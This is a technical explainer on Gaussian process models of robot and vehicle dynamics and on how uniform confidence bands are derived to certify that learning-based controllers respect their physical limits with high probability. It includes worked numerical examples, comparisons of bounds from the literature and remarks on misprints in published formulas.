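# Gaussian process dynamics models and high-probability safety certificates

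## What is a Gaussian process dynamics model?

A Gaussian process dynamics model is a statistical model, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a physical system changes from one moment to the next and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Control engineers choose inputs, such as motor torques or steering angles, to make a robot, vehicle or chemical plant behave as intended. Most of their methods need a model of the system, and most real systems have limits, such as a table that a robot arm must not hit or the edges of a road. If the model is wrong, an input predicted to respect these limits may break them. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have used the uncertainty estimates from Gaussian process models to prove, under stated assumptions, that a controller will respect its limits with high probability even though part of the dynamics is unknown.

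### Known physics and an unknown error

The state x collects the quantities that describe the system at one instant. For a car these are its position, heading, velocities and yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis). The input u is whatever the controller sets. Time advances in steps, and the next state is a sum of three terms:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

Here h is the engineer's physics model, g is the error of that model, and w is noise that takes a new value at every step. The function g is fixed but unknown. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the split into h and g for a learning method whose motivating example is a self-driving car, which should improve with experience but cannot learn by trying random actions. The model h can be crude. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using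 Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from only a linear approximation that a controller can stabilise, and an engineer with no physics model can set h to zero.

For a robot arm, g has several sources. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, list contact with the environment, inaccurate values for moments of inertia and centres of mass, and slow changes under mechanical stress. The error can be large. The chapter *Regression* in the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006) covers a hydraulic arm with seven joints, light and compliant enough to violate the assumptions of rigid-body physics. The task was to predict the torque at one joint from the arm's motion. On a scale where guessing the average scores about 1, the rigid-body model had a squared error of 0.104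 and Gaussian process regression 0.011. (Engineers had tuned the physics model on a larger data set, so retuning it on this one would probably have narrowed the gap.)

In a racing car, most of the model error comes from the tyres. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (2026) therefore applies g only to the two velocities and the yaw rate, which tyre forces affect directly, and uses the physics model alone for the rest of the state. *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model* (2024) reports evidence for the same idea from a real car on a 1,087-metre track. Adding a learned error term brought the predicted sideways velocity and yaw rate closer to the measured ones.

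Data about g come from ordinary operation. After each step, the engineer subtracts the physics prediction h(z) from the measured next state xₜ₊₁, where z = (x, u) is the state and input together. The difference, y = xₜ₊₁ − h(z), is g(z) plus noise. A log of N steps gives N pairs (z, y), and the task is to estimate g from these noisy samples.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A user can therefore predict g at a new input with finite matrices, even though g is defined at infinitely many inputs, because only the new input and the N measured ones matter.

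The user begins with a prior, the distribution before any data. Its mean is usually zero, which for an error term amounts to the guess that the physics is right. Its other ingredient is the kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the values of g at two inputs are correlated. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = a² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between z and z′, a is the prior standard deviation of g, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance one has to move before g can change much. Functions drawn from this prior have derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein considered that unrealistic for many physical processes, as Rasmussen and Williams relate, and recommended the Matérn family, which has an extra parameter ν for smoothness. With ν = 3/2 the kernel is a²(1 + √3r/ℓ) exp(−√3r/ℓ) and the functions have one derivative (in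 the mean-square sense); with ν = 5/2 it is a²(1 + √5r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5r/ℓ) and they have two. The choice also settles which functions a later proof can cover, namely those in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Linear functions lie outside the space of the squared exponential, for example, which is why Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, added a linear kernel to it.

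Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior. Let y be the list of N measurements, K the N × N matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and those inputs, s² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. Then the posterior mean and variance of g at z are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(z)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data. The measured values y do not appear in the variance formula, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, σ depends only on where the engineer measured. A measurement far from its predicted value therefore shifts the mean but results in the same σ as an expected measurement at that point.

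With a single data point the matrices shrink to numbers and the calculation fits on a line. Take a one-dimensional input, a = 1, ℓ = 1 and s = 0.1, and suppose the error at z = 0 measured 0.5. Then K + s² = 1.01. At the nearby input z = 0.2 the kernel value is exp(−0.02) = 0.980, so

μ = 0.980 × 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.485 and σ² = 1 − 0.980² / 1.01 = 0.049, or σ = 0.22.

At the distant input z = 3, the kernel value is exp(−4.5) = 0.011, so μ is about 0.005 and σ is 1.00 to two decimals, which is nearly the prior. Near the measurement, μ is close to the measured value and most of the prior uncertainty is gone.

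The formulas above handle only one output, but a state has several components. The usual solution is to fit an independent GP to each component of the error, all with the same inputs z.

The numbers a, ℓ and s are called hyperparameters, and engineers normally fit them too. They choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the measurements after averaging over every function in the prior:

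log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term rewards agreement with the data, and the second penalises a prior so flexible that it could have produced almost anything. *Regression* gives an example with data generated at ℓ = 1 and s = 0.1. Fixing ℓ at 0.3 and refitting the other hyperparameters reduced the noise estimate to 0.00005, because the function then wiggled through every point. Fixing ℓ at 3 raised the estimate to 0.89, because nearly all the variation had to count as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values. However, it can have several local optima, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that gradient-based fitting can therefore return unreliable results.

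A GP's predictions and uncertainty depend strongly on these hyperparameters. In the one-point example, changing ℓ from 1 to 3 cuts σ at the distant input from 1.00 to 0.80 without any new measurement. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a car that has to learn the height profile of rippled terrain from data with a gap in the middle. With fitted hyperparameters, the GP's uncertainty grew across the gap, but with the wrong ones, the prediction was biased and the uncertainty was too small.

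### Uncertainty that data can remove

The posterior standard deviation σ measures uncertainty about the fixed function g. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it exists only because data are limited. The process noise w is a separate source of uncertainty, because the next disturbance would be random even if g were known exactly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction for GP regression, treating the noise variance as aleatoric and the rest of the predictive variance as epistemic.

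Repeating the measurement at z = 0 separates the two. At that input, σ is about 0.1 after one measurement and 0.01 after a hundred, and it keeps falling with more. Individual measurements still scatter around g(0) with a standard deviation of 0.1. The separation is imperfect because the formula for σ² includes s², so σ falls more slowly when the measurements are noisier. *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression* (2023) points out this dependence on s² when discussing the use of the word "epistemic" for σ².

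The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and noise matters once a controller plans several steps ahead. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues stress in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) that epistemic uncertainty does not vary with time. If a physics model underestimates a tyre's grip at some speed, it will do so whenever the car returns to that speed, whereas noise may push the car left at one step and right at the next. A method that treats g as a fresh unknown at each step allows for impossible systems in which g changes between steps, so it is more cautious than necessary.

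Some papers assume there is no process noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Jagdt and colleagues, treat the system as deterministic and put the noise in the measurements. The regression formulas are the same in both settings, but the safety argument differs because measurement noise corrupts the data, while process noise also disturbs the system's motion.

### Why Gaussian processes, and what they cost

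Neural networks can also learn g and cope better with large data sets, but Schoellig and colleagues describe getting reliable uncertainty estimates from such flexible models as still non-trivial. A GP provides μ and σ in closed form. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses GPs for this reason and because they permit theoretical analysis. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, GPs also estimate functions well from few data and need little design work. Needing few data is a large advantage on a physical machine, where every data point requires an experiment.

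Exact regression requires a lot of computation because it has to factorise the N × N matrix K + s²I. This takes about N³/6 operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. The hydraulic arm had 44,484 training points, so one factorisation would take about 15 trillion operations, and fitting hyperparameters requires a new factorisation at every trial value. The textbook result therefore came from an approximation built on 4,096 points. Many such approximations exist, but a safety proof needs an error bound that holds over the whole domain, and Jagdt and colleagues found none for the earlier scalable methods. Their own method replaces the kernel with M trigonometric functions, which reduces the cubic term from N³ to M³. It has an error bound that holds over the whole domain, slightly wider than the exact one to account for the approximation.

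### From an uncertainty band to a safety certificate

Three definitions recur in the proofs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Noise w is sub-Gaussian with scale R if its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, formally if the expectation of exp(cw) is at most exp(c²R²/2) for every number c; zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R qualifies. A safe set is a set of states, all within the limits, that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. The last condition excludes states that are within the limits but lead to a violation, such as that of a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall.

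The certificates share a common shape. They begin with assumptions about g and the noise: typically that g lies in the kernel's function space with a known bound on its complexity, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian. Something of the sort is unavoidable, because with no assumptions on the unknown dynamics, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, nobody can certify any controller as safe. From the assumptions and the data follows a scaling factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

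|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every input z at once.

This is the confidence band. Berkenkamp and colleagues call a model with this property well-calibrated, and their safety argument applies to any well-calibrated model, including ones that are not GPs.

The engineer then picks a condition that guarantees safety and checks that it holds for every function inside the band. This step involves no further probability about g. Suppose the controller in the one-point example can handle any error below 1. With β = 2 for illustration, the band at z = 0.2 reaches 0.485 + 2 × 0.22 = 0.93, so the input passes. At z = 3 it reaches 2.0, so the input fails. The true error at z = 3 may be tiny, but the data cannot rule out a large one, so the controller must avoid this input until closer measurements narrow the band.

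The true g lies in the band with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it does, any condition that holds for every function in the band also holds for the real system. Each state component has its own band, and each band may fail to contain the true function. Jagdt and colleagues therefore prove that their controller keeps the system within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − nδ, where n is the number of state components, provided that it starts with a feasible plan and has a backup controller that is already safe in some region. Their simulated pendulum has two components and δ = 0.05, so the guaranteed probability is at least 90 per cent.

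## How is a confidence band for the whole dynamics function derived?

The usual range of plausible values for a GP prediction is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. If g were a random draw from the GP prior, this interval would contain g(z) about 95 per cent of the time at any one input z. On a grid of 1,000 inputs, about 45 of the intervals would miss on average. A safety proof needs the intervals to contain g at every input at once, because one badly underestimated error can be enough to send a robot past its limits. This must also hold at all times, since the controller may refit the GP as data arrive, and each refit can produce new intervals that miss g.

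One repair is to widen the intervals. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so an engineer can divide δ among the inputs. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) did this in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, which studies algorithms that search for the best input of an unknown function by noisy trials. For one data set and m inputs, their argument gives β = √(2 ln(m/δ)), which is 4.8 for 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01. But a state space contains infinitely many inputs, so this formula gives no finite β. The calculation also still treats g as a random draw, although a robot's dynamics are one fixed function. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for a bound whose probability refers only to the process that generates the data. Such bounds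 exist, and they replace the prior over functions with an assumed limit on how complex g can be.

### The function space and its norm

The kernel supplies the measure of complexity. Take any inputs z₁, …, zₘ and any weights α₁, …, αₘ, and add up the kernel functions centred on those inputs:

f(z) = α₁k(z, z₁) + … + αₘk(z, zₘ)

With the squared exponential kernel, this is a sum of smooth bumps, some upward and some downward. Its squared norm is

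‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of all such sums and their limits in this norm. The GP's posterior mean μ is always in the RKHS because it is a kernel sum with weights (K + s²I)⁻¹y.

"Reproducing" refers to a property that does most of the work in the proofs. The space has an inner product, and the inner product of f with the kernel function centred on z is f(z). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the product of the two norms, then gives two bounds:

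|f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(z, z)

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(z, z) − 2k(z, z′) + k(z′, z′))

A function with a small norm can therefore be neither very large nor very steep. Suppose the kernel is the squared exponential with a = 1 and ℓ = 1, and f falls from +1 to −1. The smallest norm f can have is 1.42 if the fall happens over three length-scales, and 10.05 if it happens over a fifth of a length-scale.

The central assumption is that g lies in this space and that ‖g‖ ≤ B for a user-supplied number B (whether anyone can know such a number is a separate problem). Without B, no finite band is possible. A function can be zero at every measured input and still rise between them, and the data would look the same as if it were zero everywhere. The bound on the norm limits how high the function can rise. Far from all data, where σ is close to 1, a function with norm 10 can reach nearly 10, which is five times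 the edge of the two-standard-deviation interval.

A second assumption is that the noise in each measurement is sub-Gaussian with scale R, conditional on everything that happened before the measurement, including the choice of its input. The conditioning matters in control because a controller uses earlier noisy measurements to choose its next input. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, and R does not have to match s. In these proofs s² (written λ in many papers) is only a setting of the regression formulas, while R describes the actual noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, stress that the GP prior and its Gaussian noise model are only aids to designing the algorithm and have nothing to do with how the data arise.

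### Splitting the error

Let ε be the list of the N noise values, and let v(z) = (K + s²I)⁻¹k(z) be the weights that multiply the measurements in the prediction at z. Then μ(z) = Σ vᵢ(z)(g(zᵢ) + εᵢ), and the error splits in two:

g(z) − μ(z) = [g(z) − Σ vᵢ(z)g(zᵢ)] − Σ vᵢ(z)εᵢ

The bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements were perfect. By the reproducing property, it equals the inner product of g with the function k(·, z) − Σ vᵢ(z)k(·, zᵢ), so it is at most B times the norm of that function. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, work the norm out from the double sum above. Its square is

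k(z, z) − 2v(z)ᵀk(z) + v(z)ᵀKv(z) = σ²(z) − s²|v(z)|²,

where |v(z)| is the ordinary length of the list of weights. This is at most σ²(z), so the bracket is at most Bσ(z). No probability has entered so far. The posterior standard deviation started out as the spread of a random function, but here it is a distance, an upper limit on how far the kernel function at z lies from the combination of kernel functions that the regression uses in its place.

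The noise part looks harder, because the weights differ at every input and the bound must cover all of them. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz separates the input from the noise:

|Σ vᵢ(z)εᵢ| ≤ (σ(z)/s) √E, where E = εᵀK(K + s²I)⁻¹ε

The input z now appears only in σ(z). The number E depends on the data alone, so a single bound on E covers every z.

### A noise bound that holds at all times

Mathematicians call a bound on E a self-normalised concentration inequality, because E measures the accumulated noise relative to a matrix that itself grows with the data. The proof resembles an argument about gambling. Pick any fixed function b, and after N measurements compute

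M(b) = exp(Σ b(zᵢ)εᵢ/R − ½ Σ b(zᵢ)²).

M(b) starts at 1, and each measurement multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 because the noise is sub-Gaussian. M(b) therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who plays at fair or unfavourable odds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the gambler has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding 100 times the original stake, however long the game lasts. Because the inequality covers all times together, the proof needs no union bound over time.

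One more step connects the fortune to E. The average of M(b) over functions b drawn from a GP with kernel k/s² is still a fortune of the same kind, and the average has a closed form:

exp(E/2R²) / √det(I + K/s²)

With probability at least 1 − δ this stays below 1/δ at all times, and solving for E gives E ≤ R²[ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)]. Together with the bracket, this proves |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every input and every N, where

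β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

This is hard to make rigorous because an RKHS can have infinitely many dimensions. Chowdhury and Gopalan held that the standard averaging argument fails in that case, so they built a more complicated "double mixture". Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, showed that one can simply prove the result for the first n dimensions and let n grow. They also pointed out that the inequality was already essentially a corollary in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis (2012), *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, which the central papers on kernel bandits had not cited.

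### Information gain and the successive forms of β

Half the log-determinant, ½ ln det(I + K/s²), is the information gain: the mutual information between the measurements and the function when both follow the GP model. Srinivas and colleagues write it as a sum over measurements,

½ Σᵢ ln(1 + σ²ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ)/s²),

where σᵢ₋₁ is the posterior standard deviation just before measurement i. A measurement in unknown territory adds a lot and a repeat in a familiar place adds little, so β grows with the variety of the data more than with their number.

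The earlier bounds use the maximum information gain γ, the largest information gain that any N inputs in the domain could produce. It can be computed before any data exist, so a designer can use it to predict how fast learning will go. Finding the maximum exactly is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known), but greedily picking the most uncertain input at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of it. Dividing the greedy value by 0.63 therefore gives an upper limit on γ.

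Srinivas and colleagues also derived how γ grows. It grows like d ln N for linear functions of d inputs, like (ln N)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, and like N^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) times a logarithm for a Matérn kernel. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, note that results stated in terms of γ are incomplete until γ itself is bounded. Their bound lowers the Matérn exponent to d/(2ν + d), up to logarithms. For a pendulum with two state variables and one torque, d = 3, and with ν = 5/2 the exponent falls from 0.71 to 0.38. The smaller exponent matters because β contains the square root of γ, and the band narrows only if σ shrinks faster than β grows.

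The first band for a fixed g came from Srinivas and colleagues, who assumed that the noise never exceeds s in size. Their scaling factor (they write β for its square) is

β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)),

with t one more than the number of measurements. The factor 300 and the cubed logarithm come from an inequality by Freedman for sums with limited step sizes, applied step by step with a union bound over time. Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced that argument with a self-normalised inequality, allowed sub-Gaussian noise, and obtained

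β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The theorem sets the noise parameter s² just above 1. For other values of s², one can rescale the kernel, which changes the factor R to R/s.

The next improvement came from Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), who observed in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that a control engineer computes the band after collecting the data, and so can use the determinant of the actual matrix K instead of the worst case. For s² below 1, their β is the same as the formula derived above, which also follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. For larger s², the thesis gives a slightly smaller β. The determinant takes almost no extra computation, because it is already part of the marginal likelihood and can be read from the factorisation used for prediction.

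Two misprints matter to anyone who copies these formulas. The 2021 paper omits the division by s from its β, which can make the band far too narrow when s is below 1. For example, with g = 0, B = 0, s = 0.1 and one Gaussian measurement with standard deviation 0.1, the band extends 0.031 either side of the mean at the measured input, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.099. It would miss the true value about three times in four. The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues restores the division, but its version of Abbasi-Yadkori's formula has the determinant where its square root should be. Whitehouse and colleagues and Jagdt and colleagues both have the square root, and the next line of the 2024 paper is correct only with it. This second misprint does not compromise safety, because it makes the band wider than necessary.

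### A worked example

For a kernel with k(z, z) = 1, noise scale R = 0.1, s² = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and B = 10, R/s = 1 and the formula reduces to β = 10 + √(ln det(I + 100K) + 9.21).

Suppose the engineer measures at ten inputs so far apart that the kernel between any two is practically zero. Then K is the identity matrix, the determinant is 101¹⁰ and its logarithm is 46.15, so β = 10 + √55.36 = 17.4. If all ten measurements are instead at one input, every entry of K is 1, the determinant is 1 + 10 × 100 = 1,001 and its logarithm is 6.91, so β = 10 + √16.12 = 14.0.

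| Choice of β | Ten far-apart inputs | One input, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Customary two standard deviations | 2 | 2 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, rescaled | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Determinant form | 17.4 | 14.0 |

The middle two rows assume that the domain has room for eleven far-apart inputs, which is the worst case for γ. The reduction from 1,600 to 17.6 made the theory usable for control, at least in principle. The determinant form improves on 17.6 only when the data cluster, as they often do when a system operates around a few set points.

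Multiplying by σ gives the band's half-width. At one of the ten far-apart inputs, σ is 0.0995 and the half-width is 1.7, compared with 0.2 for the customary interval. At the input measured ten times, σ is 0.032 and the half-widths are 0.44 and 0.06 respectively. Where there are no data, the band extends 17.4 either side of the mean. This is wider than the assumption allows, since ‖g‖ ≤ 10 already implies |g(z)| ≤ 10, so an engineer can intersect the two ranges.

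β alone does not measure caution, because s changes both β and σ. With s² = 1 in the far-apart case, β drops to 10.4, but σ at a measured input rises to 0.71 and the band extends 7.4 either side. With s² = 0.0001, β is 111, yet the band extends only 1.1 either side at a measured input, though elsewhere it is too wide to be useful. Whitehouse and colleagues varied s in their analysis of GP-UCB, the bandit algorithm that always tries the input where the upper edge of the band is highest. They let s² grow with the number of trials, at a rate set by the smoothness of the kernel, and proved that the algorithm's average loss tends to zero for Matérn kernels, which earlier analyses could not show in general. They also report a result by Lattimore that rules out, in general, a self-normalised inequality with a better dependence on the information gain, so further progress has to come from another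 part of the argument.

The gap between 2 and 17 has affected how researchers use the theorems. According to the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, control researchers commonly cited the theorems but ran their controllers with a constant β chosen by hand. The paper's examples include the learning method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. A constant may well work, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies to the controller. Nobody can derive such a constant from properties of the machine either, whereas B, R and δ each have a meaning. However, B alone accounts for 10 of the 17.4 in the example, and the bound must hold for the worst-case function with that norm. A typical function may stay well inside a much narrower band.

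### Several state components

The derivation covers one output. With n state components, each GP has its own B, R and β, and the n bands together enclose the error vector in a box at every input. The union bound gives an overall probability of at least 1 − nδ, even if the noise is dependent across components.

Giving each of the n bands a failure probability of δ/n keeps the overall failure probability at δ. This raises β only slightly, since δ enters through a logarithm under a square root. In the far-apart example, with an overall failure probability of 0.01, going from one component to twelve raises each β from 17.4 to 17.8. For a single output, lowering the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises β from 17.4 to 18.6, a smaller effect than that of collecting data at ten inputs. These small failure probabilities depend on the noise being sub-Gaussian, since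 they concern its extreme tails.

### Noise that is not sub-Gaussian

Some noise has heavier tails. Teutsch and colleagues give the example of wind power forecast errors, which can be modelled with sub-exponential distributions. For such noise w, the expectation of exp(cw) is guaranteed to be at most exp(c²ν²/2) only when |c| is below some limit 1/α. For noise with even heavier tails, only the variance may be known.

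They return to the noise term Σ vᵢ(z)εᵢ but do not separate the input from the noise. At a single input the term is a weighted sum of independent noise values, and standard inequalities apply. With probability at least 1 − δ its size is at most

- R|v(z)| √(2 ln(2/δ)) for sub-Gaussian noise,
- the larger of ν|v(z)| √(2 ln(2/δ)) and 2α|v(z)|∞ ln(2/δ) for sub-exponential noise, where |v(z)|∞ is the largest weight in size,
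- R|v(z)| / √δ for noise with variance at most R².

Extending the bound to all inputs requires a fine grid over the domain, a union bound over the grid points and an allowance for the gaps between them, which is possible because the kernel is continuous. A separate union bound covers all times. Whether the band stays narrow enough to be useful depends on the tails. Dividing δ = 0.01 among a million grid points raises the sub-Gaussian factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) from 3.3 to 6.2 and the variance-only factor 1/√δ from 10 to 10,000.

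Even for ordinary sub-Gaussian noise, the result can be much tighter than the determinant form, for two reasons. First, the noise term scales with |v(z)|, which is small where there are no data, whereas σ(z) is large there. Second, the bracket keeps its exact value, B√(σ² − s²|v|²). At a measured input in the far-apart example, the square root is 0.0099, a tenth of σ. On a one-dimensional domain forty length-scales long, with a million grid points, the band at that input extends about 0.8 on either side instead of 1.7. In simulations with up to 1,000 data points and three input dimensions, Teutsch and colleagues found a smaller total band than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the difference grew with the dimension.

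The theorem assumes that the measured inputs are fixed in advance. Data from a running robot do not satisfy this assumption, because the next state depends on the last disturbance and a learning controller chooses its inputs using past data. The self-normalised inequality, however, allows each input to depend on earlier noise.

Teutsch and colleagues tested what the width of the band means for a controller on a simulated system with one state:

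xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ − 1 + g(xₜ), with g(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x)

The controller knows everything except g. At each step it must choose an input of size at most 2.05 that keeps the next state at or above 0.05xₜ for every g in the band. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which such an input exists, so it doesn't measure how often the controller stays safe. With sub-Gaussian noise, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. An alternative bound for independent noise and inputs, from the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, beat the new bound by less than 1.1 per cent when data were few. But its scaling grows with √N, and the new bound soon did better.

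A further test used chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential, so none of the sub-Gaussian bounds applied. With the sub-exponential bound, the controller found an admissible input at some test states from the start and at 71.6 per cent of them after 1,000 data points. With a bound that first discards extreme measurements, this share fell to zero after about 50 points because the band widened faster than the data could narrow it. An earlier heavy-tail bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan never produced an admissible input. Neither did the variance-only bound, which is valid when only the variance of the noise is known but was too wide in this test.

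Other recent work keeps the self-normalised form and changes the inequality inside it. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives replacements for the bound on E and inserts them into GP-UCB, which changes only the noise term and leaves the norm term as it was. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) extends Freedman's inequality, the tool behind the 2009 bound, so that the limit on the accumulated variance can depend on past data instead of being fixed beforehand. The resulting self-normalised inequality uses the noise variance and does not depend on the dimension of the function space.

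### Gaussian processes built from trigonometric features

All these results concern the exact GP. Jagdt and colleagues' approximate version, which uses M trigonometric functions and takes less computation, has its own confidence band. The derivation of that band shows what an approximation adds to β.

A kernel that depends only on the difference z − z′ is a weighted mixture of waves of all frequencies. For the squared exponential kernel, the weights fall off like a Gaussian, so high frequencies contribute little. Jagdt and colleagues put the frequencies on a regular grid, keep those with the largest weights and drop the rest. Regression then means fitting the M coefficients of the kept waves. Any function g in the space of the full grid splits into a part Pg that the kept waves can represent and a remainder g − Pg.

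The remainder enters the error twice. At the input z it is missing from the prediction, which adds |g(z) − Pg(z)| to the band. It is also present in every measurement, where it acts like a systematic error, and this adds a third term to β:

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + βσ(z)

β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + ΦᵀΦ/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + (effect of the remainder on the data)

Here Φ is the N × M matrix of the waves' values at the measured inputs, so the determinant involves an M × M matrix. The remainder is at most 2B times the square root of the total weight of the dropped waves. For the squared exponential, the paper expresses this as an explicit integral that a computer can evaluate, so the band requires nothing from the user beyond what the exact GP requires.

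The approximation needs a slightly different assumption, that g belongs to the space of a periodic kernel, because waves on a regular grid repeat after a fixed period. If the period is longer than the domain, the effect of this periodicity fades exponentially with the margin. In a one-dimensional test with 200 noisy samples, averaged over 100 random functions, the extra width of the band shrank as the number of waves grew, and nearly all of it came from the third term in β. For the simulated pendulum, the number of waves was chosen to keep the remainder below 5 × 10⁻⁶ in one state component and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the other. The controller then gathered about as much information about g as it did with the exact GP, and its computing time hardly depended on the size of the initial data set.

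## What is the stated probability a probability over?

When an engineer certifies a robot as safe with probability 99 per cent, that probability can be over three sources of randomness. The first is the noise in the training data, since different measurements would have produced a different band. The second is the dynamics, if the engineer treats g as a random draw from the GP prior. The third is the process noise w, a new random disturbance at every step while the robot runs.

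The bands derived so far use the frequentist reading, in which g is fixed and only the data are random. In the Bayesian reading, g is also random, so the probability averages over functions drawn from the prior as well as over the data.

### One robot a thousand times, or a thousand robots

The difference appears even when a robot's model error is a single number g, the same in every state. Suppose g has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the engineer takes one measurement y = g + ε, where the noise ε also has standard deviation 1. The GP formulas then give μ = y/2 and σ = 0.71, so the usual 95 per cent interval is y/2 ± 1.39.

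Now imagine 1,000 robots whose errors follow the prior, each measured once. About 950 of the intervals will contain the error of their own robot. If the engineer instead takes one robot and repeats its measurement 1,000 times, the count depends on which robot it is:

| True error g of the one robot | Intervals containing g, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 994 |
| 1 | 962 |
| 2 | 780 |
| 3 | 410 |
| 4 | 110 |
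| 5 | 13 |

For a robot with g = 5, the interval fails about 99 times in 100. The estimate y/2 is halfway between the measurement and the prior guess of zero, so it is 2.5 too low on average, and the interval extends only 1.39 on either side of it. Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95 per cent, because errors near zero are common and the interval covers them slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, while only about one robot in 16,000 has an error of 4 or more in size.

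The interval y ± 1.96 contains g in 95 per cent of reruns, whatever the value of g, and is only 41 per cent wider. There is no equally easy fix for a whole function, because a frequentist band needs the norm bound B.

Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, found the same failure in ordinary GP regression. They took a fixed, continuous function with a sharp peak, sampled it with noise and fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel, choosing the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size. At the peak, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the function's value in 1 per cent of the runs with 100 samples, 1 per cent with 500 and none with 1,000. At another input, coverage was 98, 92 and 97 per cent. More data did not help at the peak because the intervals narrowed (from 0.40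 to 0.18 on average) while the fit remained too smooth.

They also proved that, in an idealised version of the problem, coverage tends to zero for every function whose Fourier coefficients shrink at a steady polynomial rate. Multiplying the interval width by the logarithm of the sample size restored coverage at the peak to between 96 and 100 per cent, but made the intervals five to seven times as wide.

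### A uniform band from the prior

An engineer who accepts the Bayesian reading still needs an error band that holds at every input. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche derived one in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) by extending the grid argument of Srinivas and colleagues to a continuous domain.

They lay a grid of M points over the domain, such that every input lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At the grid points, Srinivas and colleagues' union bound applies unchanged, with β = √(2 ln(M/δ)). (Lederer and colleagues write β for the square of this factor.)

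It remains to cover the gaps. Between an input and its nearest grid point, g can change by at most L_g τ and μ by at most L_μ τ, where L_g and L_μ are Lipschitz constants, and σ can change by at most some amount ω(τ). Adding these up gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) + (L_g + L_μ)τ + βω(τ) for every input z at once.

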